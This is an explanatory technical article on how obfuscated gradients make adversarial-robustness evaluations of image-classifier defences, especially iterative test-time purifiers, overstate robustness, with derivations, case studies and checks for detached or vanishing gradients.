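# Obfuscated gradients in evaluating defences with non-differentiable or long iterative inference

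## How robustness is measured, and how a failed attack looks like a strong defence

Someone who knows how a neural network classifies pictures can usually make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, and they test a defence by attacking it. The attack usually follows the gradient, which is the list of derivatives, one per pixel value, that shows in which direction the network's error grows. Such an attack fails if there is no adversarial example to find. It also fails if there are many adversarial examples but the gradient is missing, wrong or numerically useless, and the results table looks the same in both cases. Researchers call gradients obfuscated when the design of the defence spoils them. Defences that run an optimiser, a projection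 or a generative model on every input before classifying it are especially prone to this problem.

### What the attacker may do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would move each one into a wrong class of their choosing. This worked on every network they studied. In one example, AlexNet, an image classifier, labels a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after such changes. Random noise was much less effective. Even when it made handwritten digits hard for a person to read, the network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with 0% after the much fainter optimised changes. Adversarial examples seem to sit in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. Finding them requires knowing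 which way to change the image, and the gradient provides that information.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, which is harder. The capability is normally a limit, ε, on the distance between the original image and the altered one. Under the most common measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With the usual budget of 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8.

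Evaluations conventionally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defence procedure. The defender may keep secret only something like a cryptographic key, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, and the attacker still knows their distribution. Carlini and colleagues admit that norm limits describe real attackers poorly, since real attackers have no reason to measure how much they change pixel values. They defend the limits by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The limits also make it possible to refute a claim of robustness by experiment.

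### Projected gradient descent

Once the threat model is in place, attacking a classifier is a maximisation problem. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gets further from the right label $y$ on image $x$. The attacker wants the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

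The standard way to go about it is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick of the field. (The attacker really climbs the loss. The name comes from descending its negative.) Starting at the original image, or at a random point near it, the attacker repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

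Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest allowed image, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to the allowed range. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the derivative stays positive. A fifth step would make it 110, and the projection returns it to 108. An older attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, is the special case of a single step of size ε.

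Taking the sign discards the size of the derivative, so a derivative of 0.000001 that is only rounding error moves the pixel exactly as far as a large, meaningful one. Only a derivative of exactly zero leaves the pixel where it was. PGD with a useless gradient therefore runs without an error and returns a perturbed image that is within budget and looks ordinary, but doesn't fool the model.

The loss surface of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment supports trusting PGD on the kinds of networks they tested, which were ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained on attacked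 images, but not on a model whose gradients are broken, because all 100,000 runs would follow the same bad signal. Many recent evaluations use APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step sizes, or AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks built around APGD, but both still depend heavily on the gradient.

### Why the reported figure can only be too high

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the allowed perturbation. Measuring it exactly would require finding the worst allowed perturbation for every image, which nobody can do for a network of useful size. Papers therefore report the share of images on which one particular attack failed.

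A random sample of images gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's average accuracy on clean images, but an attack that stops short of the maximum loss always underestimates the adversarial risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. When they repeated the kind of evaluation used by the designers of one denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defence had 75% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that estimates the direction of ascent from the model's outputs, without using its gradients.

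*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of SODEF, a defence that Kang and colleagues published in 2021. SODEF passes the internal features of an already robust classifier through a differential equation whose stable points are supposed to absorb the perturbation. The test uses 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

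- The classifier without SODEF gets 539 images right under AutoAttack.
- With SODEF added, and the AutoAttack images from the plain classifier fed to it, the count is 609.
- With SODEF added, and images from a better-chosen APGD attack on the plain classifier, the count is 522.

The last two are both transfer attacks, meaning that the attacker computes the images on one model and tries them on another. They differ so much because AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged when it cannot fool its target. The plain classifier was already robust, so most of the images given to SODEF in the weaker test were clean. Croce and colleagues instead increased the loss on every image and kept the result whether or not it fooled the plain classifier.

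So at least 87 of the 609 images that SODEF seemed to protect had an adversarial example within the budget. The apparent gain of 70 images over the plain classifier becomes a loss of 17, though SODEF did not change between the two measurements. The count of 522 comes from the best attack so far and could still fall, because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness that any number of failed attacks cannot establish.

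### Static models and test-time defences

The plain classifier in that example is a static model, meaning its weights and computation are the same for every input. A test-time defence optimises or iterates at inference, on each input or on the model's state. These iterations are the inner loop, and the attacker's iterations around them are the outer attack. Croce and colleagues sort these defences by what the inner loop can change.

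Input purification changes the image before it is classified. AID-purifier, which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a second network trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones. The purifier takes ten PGD steps on the image to make the second network rate it as less perturbed, then passes it to an unchanged static model. This is the same algorithm the attacker uses, including the gradient signs and projections.

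Model adaptation adjusts the network and leaves the input image unchanged. In a defence that Chen and colleagues published the same year, the inner loop adds small corrections to each layer's activations so that they return to the patterns that clean images produce. It computes new corrections for every input and doesn't change the weights.

To test a defence that combines a purifier $P$ with a static model $f$, the attacker has to raise the loss of $f(P(x+\delta))$, using the full gradient through both the purifier's inner loop and the classifier. Many evaluations have instead attacked $f$ alone and then tested the combination on the resulting images. For AID-purifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this gives a robust accuracy of 56.0%, an apparent gain of almost seven points over the static model's 49.3%. When Croce and colleagues attacked the combination directly, they got 43.8%, which means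 the purifier had made the classifier easier to fool.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

The general condition behind these false readings is gradient masking. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which used it for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for example by replacing the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. A masked gradient may still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes the condition geometrically, as a local gradient that does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress the image before classifying it, replaced the gradient of one compression model with random noise and measured about the same robustness as before, so the attack had been gaining little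 from the real gradient.

Gradient masking can occur even in a model with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data to floating-point arithmetic. The networks were so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the derivative rounded to zero.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, and describes three kinds.

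**Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because an operation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel either leaves the string unchanged or flips a bit, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, as can a defence made entirely of differentiable operations if following its gradient does not increase the loss over any distance.

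**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at inference. If the defence randomly resizes and pads each image, the gradient from one run is specific to that run's resizing, and the next run will use a different one.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from long computation. A defence that repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next is in effect an extremely deep network, and the derivative through it can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

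These kinds of obfuscated gradients help locate the problem, but a defence can have more than one, and a designer who checks for them one by one can wrongly rule one out. Hedge Defense, a purifier by Wu and colleagues, starts its inner loop from a random point, yet the paper that presents it, *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021), concludes that neither stochastic gradients nor vanishing or exploding gradients apply. Croce and colleagues accounted for the random start in their attack and measured a robust accuracy of 61.0%, below both the reported 65.7% and the static model's 63.0% on its own.

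### The 2018 case study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and the seventh partially, each under the threat model its designers had stated.

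| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Test data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations (compression, patching and others) | shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
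| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST digits, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

A budget of 0.031 is roughly 8/255, and the ℓ2 figures are root-mean-square changes over the whole image. Where a defence was combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), the table gives results for the defence alone. The combination did not always help. The new attack cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

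The attacks combined a few techniques. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass but computes gradients through a smooth substitute. The most common substitute is the identity function, as though the purifier returned its input unchanged. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many samples of the defence's randomness. Athalye and colleagues also proposed a change of variables for inner loops that make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker then searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

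Textbooks tend to simplify the outcome, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) slightly overstates it as "7 of 9 ICLR'18 defenses do not work". Local intrinsic dimensionality was intended as a way to characterise adversarial inputs, not as a defence, and Defense-GAN kept 55% of its accuracy. Defense-GAN is an iterative defence that uses gradient descent to find the closest image a generative model can produce, then classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the images the generator can produce, so a perfect search would return them unaltered and the defence would have 0% accuracy. The real search is imperfect and shifts the images enough to spoil this attack, and the fallback attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. It is debatable whether a defence should be credited with robustness that comes from its own optimiser's inaccuracy,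 and the 55% figure does not settle the question because it is an upper bound.

PixelDefend is a more typical case. It alters each image before classification to make it more probable under a generative model. Its designers had dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole procedure, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. They claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

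### What iteration adds

Evaluations continued to overestimate robustness after the 2018 list appeared. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) re-examined CLIPure, a 2025 purifier with an inner optimisation loop, whose two variants had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When the gradient was computed properly through the loop, both fell to 0.0%. Wesego and Rooshenas were presenting a competing purifier, so they had some interest in the outcome, but their choice of attack settings is unlikely to explain a fall to zero. They add that the result does not discredit test-time optimisation in general. Designers of purifiers built on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps, now often acknowledge the problem. For example, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which standard AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such purifiers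 because of gradient obfuscation, and it switches to a version with full gradients.

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defences and found that the reported accuracy was too high for every one. They describe three difficulties with the gradients of an iterative defence. First, the inner loop may not be differentiable, for instance because it contains projections like the one in PGD. Second, the obvious remedy, BPDA with the identity approximation, computes gradients as if the loop returned its input unchanged. This attack can grow weaker as the number of iterations rises, because after forty steps a purifier may be doing something quite different. Third, even if every step is differentiable and the attacker needs no approximation, the full gradient is a product with one factor for each iteration, so it may vanish or explode over a long loop.

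## Finding where the defence loses the gradient: projections, sign steps and detached computations

An inner loop is a chain of simple operations whose derivatives an evaluator can work out on paper. Doing this before running any attack shows what the full gradient should be, so the evaluator can check whether the software computes it. Projections lose very little of the gradient, although Croce and colleagues give them as a reason why a loop may not be differentiable. Signs and discrete choices lose more. A default setting in the code can also drop the purifier's whole contribution to the gradient without any error message.

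### One step of a purifier

Take a purifier that, like AID-purifier, runs PGD on the output of a second network, written here as an auxiliary loss $E$. It receives an image $x$, which the attacker may already have altered, sets $z_0 = x$ and repeats:

$$u_k = z_k - \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla E(z_k)\right), \qquad z_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\Pi_{x,\rho}(u_k)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the inner step size. The projection $\Pi_{x,\rho}$ keeps every pixel value within $\rho$ of its value in $x$, and the clip keeps it in the valid range, often called the pixel box. Other purifiers round the image, project it onto a fixed surface, or compute several candidates and keep the best.

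Deep-learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the operations that ran on a given input. It gives the following results for the operations above.

| Operation | Derivative | What automatic differentiation misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to the pixel box | 1 inside the box, 0 outside | nothing, except exactly at the edges |
| Projecting $u$ onto an ℓ∞ ball around $x$ | inside: 1 for $u$, 0 for $x$; outside: 0 for $u$, 1 for $x$ | the part for $x$, if the code holds the centre constant |
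| Projecting onto a fixed subspace with orthonormal basis $V$ | $VV^\top$ | nothing |
| Projecting onto a sphere of radius $r$ | $\frac{r}{\lVert u\rVert}\left(I-\hat u\hat u^\top\right)$, with $\hat u = u/\lVert u\rVert$ | nothing, except at $u=0$ |
| Taking the sign | 0 | a jump of 2 where the argument changes sign |
| Rounding | 0 | a jump of one level, halfway between levels |
| Keeping the best of several candidates | the derivative of the winner | a jump when a different candidate wins |

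The zeros from clipping and projecting are mostly genuine. If the purifier pushes a pixel below black and the clip returns it to black, a slightly different input gives black too, so the attacker has nothing to gain there. The same goes for a subspace. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so projecting it onto a subspace of 100 dimensions removes 2,972 directions from the gradient, but it also removes them from the image that the classifier receives. (One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined relies on a subspace of this kind, found by principal component analysis.)

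The ball needs more care because its centre is the input, so it moves when the attacker changes the input. Suppose a purifier would change a pixel from 110 to 100 (on a scale of 0 to 255) but may move it by at most 6. It returns 104. If the attacker raises the pixel to 111, it returns 105, so the derivative is 1. Code that treats its stored copy of the original image as a constant gives 0 instead, because the derivative with respect to $u$ is 0 outside the ball and the derivative with respect to the centre is missing. Projection onto a Euclidean ball has a more complicated formula, but the two derivatives again add up to the identity, because shifting the point and the centre by the same amount shifts the result by that amount too.

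Rounding and sign steps, like thermometer encoding, have a zero derivative almost everywhere, although an attacker can still change the output by crossing a threshold. The problem is harder to notice with discrete choices, because the software returns a plausible non-zero gradient. For example, a defence by Shi and colleagues, which Croce and colleagues also re-evaluated, tries eleven budgets for its inner loop and keeps the best result. The derivative through the selected budget is correct as long as the selection stays the same. If a small change to the input causes a different budget to be selected, the purified image jumps in a way that no derivative captures.

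### Why a signed loop differentiates to the identity

Together, these pieces give a result that is easy to miss when reading code. Since $z_0 = x$, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $x$ is the identity matrix $I$. Now suppose the derivative of $z_k$ is also $I$.

The signed step subtracts $\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla E(z_k))$, whose derivative is zero, so $u_k$ also has derivative $I$. The projection passes on the derivative of $u_k$ for a pixel inside the ball and the derivative of the centre for a pixel outside it, and both are 1. So $z_{k+1}$ has derivative $I$ before the clip, and by induction the same holds after any number of iterations.

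The pixel box is the only exception. When the clip takes effect on a pixel, that pixel's derivative becomes 0 and stays 0 in later iterations unless the ball projection takes effect on the pixel again and restores the derivative to 1. The result is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, with the zeros at pixels close to black or white. The argument holds almost everywhere, failing only where a value lies exactly on a boundary or a sign is about to flip.

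For such a purifier, the full gradient is therefore the classifier's gradient at the purified image, except at clipped pixels. The identity approximation computes this same classifier gradient, since Athalye and colleagues define it as evaluating $\nabla f$ at the purifier's output. An evaluator who reports "full gradient" and "BPDA with identity" as two separate checks on a signed loop has run nearly the same attack twice. A longer loop doesn't make the gradient vanish or explode, since each step contributes a factor of one.

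This derivative is correct at each point but can be badly misleading over the distance of one attack step. For example, suppose a single pixel, again in units of 0 to 255, has $E(z) = \tfrac12(z-100)^2$. The purifier takes one signed step of 4 towards 100, so it returns $x+4$ for inputs below 100 and $x-4$ for inputs above. Suppose also that the classifier's loss grows with the purified value. The attacker starts at 99, has a budget of 4, and takes steps of 2.

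- At 99 the purified value is 103, and the derivative is 1, so the attacker moves up.
- At 101 the purified value is 97, and the derivative is still 1, so the attacker moves up again.
- At 103, the edge of the budget, the purified value is 99.

The attack lowered the loss by 4 even though every derivative was correct. The first step crossed 100, where the sign flips and the purified value drops by 8. The attacker would have done better to leave the pixel alone, or to stop just short of 100, where the purified value is almost 104.

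In a real image the sign at each pixel depends on all the other pixels, because $E$ is a neural network. Changing one corner of the image can flip signs anywhere, but the identity matrix omits these effects because its off-diagonal entries are zero. How much this harms the attack depends on how many signs flip within one attack step. If few do, the purifier adds nearly the same pattern to the image before and after the step, and the identity describes the change in its output well.

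### Detached gradients

Many purifiers use the gradient itself instead of its sign. One plain step is

$$x' = x - \eta\,\nabla E(x), \qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial x} = I - \eta H$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $E$. The matrix on the right is the Jacobian of the step, which gives the derivative of every output value with respect to every input value. An attacker who wants the full gradient multiplies the classifier's gradient at $x'$ by this matrix, so the attack needs second derivatives even though the defence uses only first ones.

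Wesego and Rooshenas describe how easily code loses the second-derivative term. In PyTorch, a purifier typically computes $\nabla E$ by calling `torch.autograd.grad`, which by default returns a detached tensor. The tensor has the right values but no record of how they depend on $x$. When the attacker later differentiates the whole defence, PyTorch treats $\eta\nabla E(x)$ as a constant, and the Jacobian comes out as $I$ instead of $I-\eta H$. The attack is then an identity approximation, even though it is labelled "full gradient" in the code. It still runs normally because the direct path from $x$ to $x'$ is intact.

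Passing `create_graph=True` fixes this by keeping the inner gradient differentiable. Setting only `retain_graph=True` leaves the gradient detached, because that option just lets the program use the same computation again. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that averaging over random samples doesn't help, because every sample's gradient lacks the same term.

A two-pixel example shows how this can make an attack fail. Let $E = \tfrac{k}{2}(x_1-x_2)^2$, which penalises differences between neighbours, and choose $\eta k = 0.5$. One step then replaces both pixels by their average, and all four entries of the true Jacobian are 0.5. Suppose the classifier's gradient at the purified image is $(3,-1)$. The correct gradient for the attacker is $(1,1)$, so both pixels should go up. With a detached tensor the attacker gets $(3,-1)$ instead, raises the first pixel by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The average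 doesn't change, so neither does the loss. Following the correct gradient with the same step would have raised the loss by 4. More iterations of the outer attack won't help here, because the purifier removes exactly the change that the detached attack makes each time.

For a general inner update $z' = U(z, g)$ with $g = \nabla E(z)$, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial g}\,H$$

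Detaching the inner gradient removes the last term. For a signed step, $\partial U/\partial g$ is already zero, so the detached code and the correct code return the same gradient. If the step divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, the term is $-\frac{\eta}{\lVert g\rVert}(I-\hat g\hat g^\top)H$, with $\hat g = g/\lVert g\rVert$, and it can become very large where the inner gradient is small. The effect of detaching therefore depends on the optimiser inside the purifier.

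The auxiliary network's architecture also matters. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Hessian of $E$ then contains only the curvature from the loss function, and automatic differentiation misses the jumps in $\nabla E$ where a unit switches on or off. Setting the right option recovers the derivative that exists, but that derivative may still poorly predict how the defence's output changes over a full attack step.

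### How TARO's evaluation meets its own requirement

Wesego and Rooshenas cite CLIPure's fall to 0.0% as evidence for keeping the second-order term. Whether to keep it is also a question for their own purifier, TARO. TARO uses a diffusion model to denoise the current image at two or three noise levels, combines the results into a target $T(x)$, and moves the image towards it by reducing $\lVert T(x) - x\rVert^2$. It holds the target constant during this step to save computation.

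If the update is a plain gradient step, the image becomes $x - 2\eta(x - T(x))$, and the true Jacobian is $(1-2\eta)I + 2\eta\,T'(x)$. If the code also holds the target $T(x)$ constant when computing the attacker's gradient, the Jacobian it uses is $(1-2\eta)I$. For small steps this is a positive multiple of the identity, so an attack that keeps only the gradient's signs gets the same directions as it would with the identity. Wesego and Rooshenas state that the target is constant only during the purifier's own update, so the attack has to restore the target's dependence on $x$.

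Their main experiments, however, use PGD with 20 iterations, averaged over 20 random samples, and a one-step approximation of the gradient through the loop. They differentiate through the complete loop only in a separate test with AutoAttack on 128 images. The table compares the two evaluations on TARO-2, which uses two noise levels; TARO-2-AA, which adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations; and two earlier purifiers, Score-Opt-O and AAOpt. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

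| Purifier | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, complete loop |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 loses 17 points against the complete loop. On 128 images, chance can easily account for a difference of up to about 8 points, so the fall is probably real, though the attacks differ in more than the gradient. The other three purifiers do no worse against the complete loop, and Score-Opt-O does better, so the supposedly stricter attack wasn't stronger against every purifier. If we take the lower figure in each row, TARO-2's lead over Score-Opt-O shrinks from 23 points to 6. No complete-loop result is reported for the version with three noise levels, which has the best main result, 88.57%.

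Wesego and Rooshenas also ran TARO without holding the target constant, to show that its robustness doesn't come from a blocked gradient. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.8 points for TARO-2 and 1.4 for the three-level version. These small drops are weaker evidence than they appear, because letting the target vary also changes the purifier's own updates, so the test compares two different defences. Both figures also come from the PGD attack with the approximate gradient. A cleaner test would keep the purifier as it is and change only the derivative that the attacker uses.

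### One inner step: the defence of Qian and colleagues

An evaluation can go wrong even when inference has no loop. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a single-step purifier in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the internal features of clean images from those of perturbed ones. At inference, the defence moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the discriminator's estimate of how likely the image is to be adversarial, then classifies the result. One variant halves the step when the discriminator's output lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which adds a discrete choice.

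The claimed robust accuracy of 65.07% on CIFAR-10 came from transfer attacks. The published code works the same way. According to its instructions, *ATLD pytorch*, the accuracy that AutoAttack prints is for the static model, and a separate script produces the figure with the inner step. Croce and colleagues changed this code only to let gradients flow through the step. They then attacked the combination with stronger losses and 100 restarts from different starting points, and robust accuracy fell to 12.6%. The static model alone has 7.7%, so the apparent gain from purification shrank from 57 points to about 5.

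Qian and colleagues ran attacks that they call adaptive, in which the attacker uses the discriminator's loss as well as the classifier's. With 20 PGD steps on both losses, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 79.48% for PGD on the classifier's loss alone. However, adding the losses does not apply the chain rule through the inner step, so the attack's gradient does not account for where that step will move an image or how the classifier will respond there.

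Their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, also show a warning sign. The version with the full step classified 85.85% of clean images correctly, but 89.07% of images under a one-step gradient attack. As with the single pixel above, the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

It would be tempting to credit the whole fall from 65.07% to 12.6% to the gradient, but at least three things changed. The attacker aimed at the combination instead of the static model, used better losses, and restarted many times. These two figures cannot separate the effects. The derivation for signed steps also limits what differentiating through the step could have contributed. Croce and colleagues describe the inner step as normalised, and Qian and colleagues, in a revised version of their paper, derive it for a general norm and then choose ℓ∞, which leaves only the sign:

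$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \log D(x)\right)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. The derivative of this step is the identity almost everywhere. Letting gradients flow through it would bring in no second-order information about the discriminator, and the attacker would simply get the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier really receives. This can be a large improvement on a gradient taken at the unpurified image, but an identity approximation would have supplied it as well. The case is good evidence against transfer attacks, and much weaker evidence for the value of differentiating exactly. The revised version still reports about 70% under AutoAttack, for both the full and the halved step.

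### Checking the derivative

An evaluator can find most of these errors in an afternoon, before running a full attack.

1. **List the operations.** Go through the code from the input to the classifier's output and write down each operation with its derivative, including comparisons, thresholds and any step that picks one result out of several. Mark every place where the derivative is zero or misses a jump. For each projection onto a ball, check that the centre still depends on the input.

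2. **Compare with finite differences.** Hold any random numbers fixed, choose a direction $v$, and compare the computed slope $v^\top\nabla L(x)$ with $\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}$, where $L$ is now the loss of the whole defence. Use several random directions as well as the sign of the computed gradient, since the attack will move in that one. Let $h$ range from a tiny value up to the attack's own step size.

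3. **Look for detached tensors.** Search the code for calls that cut the record of dependence, such as `detach`, `no_grad` and conversions to NumPy arrays, and check that the inner gradient still has a record attached.

The range of step sizes matters because different faults show up at different scales. In the single-pixel example, the computed derivative at 99 is 1, while finite differences give 1 for $h=0.5$, −1 for $h=2$, 0 for $h=4$ and 0.5 for $h=8$. If the two agree at small $h$ but disagree at the attack's step size, this points to jumps or strong curvature, and the attacker will need something better than the exact derivative. In the example with two averaged pixels, the detached gradient predicts a slope of 4 in the direction $(1,-1)$, but finite differences give 0 at every $h$. If the disagreement persists as $h$ shrinks, as it does here, the software is computing the wrong derivative.

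When $h$ is very small, the difference between two nearly equal losses may be only rounding error, because 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits. Running the check in 64-bit arithmetic usually resolves this. If the slope and the differences are all exactly zero, the likely causes are rounding, clipping, or a classifier so confident that its loss no longer changes. Repeating the check on the classifier's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities, will distinguish the last cause from the other two.

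A direct test can also detect the detached-gradient error. The tester replaces the auxiliary loss with $\tfrac{a}{2}\lVert z-c\rVert^2$, where $c$ is a fixed image and the Hessian is $aI$, and switches off the clip and the projection. One plain inner step should then have the derivative $1-\eta a$ at every pixel. With $\eta=0.1$ and $a=4$, correct code returns 0.6 and code with a detached inner gradient returns 1. A signed step returns 1 with or without detaching, because the term that detaching removes is already zero.

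## Differentiating through many iterations: vanishing and exploding gradients

Even when the software differentiates every inner step correctly, the gradient of the whole loop can be useless to an attacker. It is a product with one factor per step, so after 50 or 500 steps it may be close to zero or enormous. Loops of signed steps are an exception because nearly all of their factors are one. A gradient close to zero may mean that the purifier is insensitive to small input changes, but it may also occur when there is a class boundary well within the attacker's budget.

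### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

Suppose a purifier sets $z_0 = x$, applies the step $z_{k+1} = U(z_k)$ $T$ times, and passes $z_T$ to the classifier. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_0^\top J_1^\top \cdots J_{T-1}^\top\, \nabla \ell(z_T), \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the purified image. Automatic differentiation starts at the right and multiplies by one matrix at a time, from the last inner step back to the first, which takes a lot of memory unless the attacker recomputes some steps.

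The singular values of these matrices determine what happens to the gradient. Any Jacobian can be written as $J = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, which means that a small change along the direction $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, stretched or shrunk by the factor $\sigma_i$. Going backwards, the same factor multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along $u_i$. The product therefore obeys

$$\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}(J_0)\,\sigma_{\max}(J_1)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(J_{T-1})\,\lVert\nabla \ell(z_T)\rVert$$

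If no step's Jacobian has a singular value above 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the gradient is left after 50 steps. For the gradient to grow, some step's Jacobian must have a singular value above 1. That alone doesn't guarantee growth, because one step may stretch a direction that the next step shrinks.

The gradient can also keep a normal size while losing most of its directions. Suppose every step has singular values of 1 and 0.7 along the same two directions. After 50 steps, the gradient's component along the second direction has shrunk by a factor of about 50 million. Since 32-bit numbers carry about seven digits, adding the two components erases the smaller one. The attacker loses nothing for very small changes, because the purifier also removes changes along that direction. But the purifier may not remove larger changes, and the lost direction may be the one that leads to another class.

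Where the inner loop takes plain gradient steps on an auxiliary loss $E$, each Jacobian is $I - \eta H$ and its singular values are $|1-\eta\lambda|$, where $\lambda$ runs over the curvatures of $E$. With a small step size, the loop shrinks directions in which $E$ curves upwards, preserves flat ones and stretches those in which $E$ curves downwards. If $E$ is convex and the step size is stable, no singular value exceeds 1 and the gradient cannot explode. Real loops are rarely convex, but they can still preserve many directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) differentiates the final weights of a small digit-recognition network with respect to its initial weights. After 25 passes through the data, about 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1.

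This analysis comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by applying the same layer at every position. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) writes the training gradient as a product of Jacobians and bounds each factor by the size of the weight matrix times $\gamma$, the steepest slope of the activation function. Gradients over long stretches must vanish if the largest singular value of the weight matrix is below $1/\gamma$, and can explode only if it is above $1/\gamma$. The 2012 paper says "eigenvalue" here, but the proof requires the singular value, which *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses when it states the condition.

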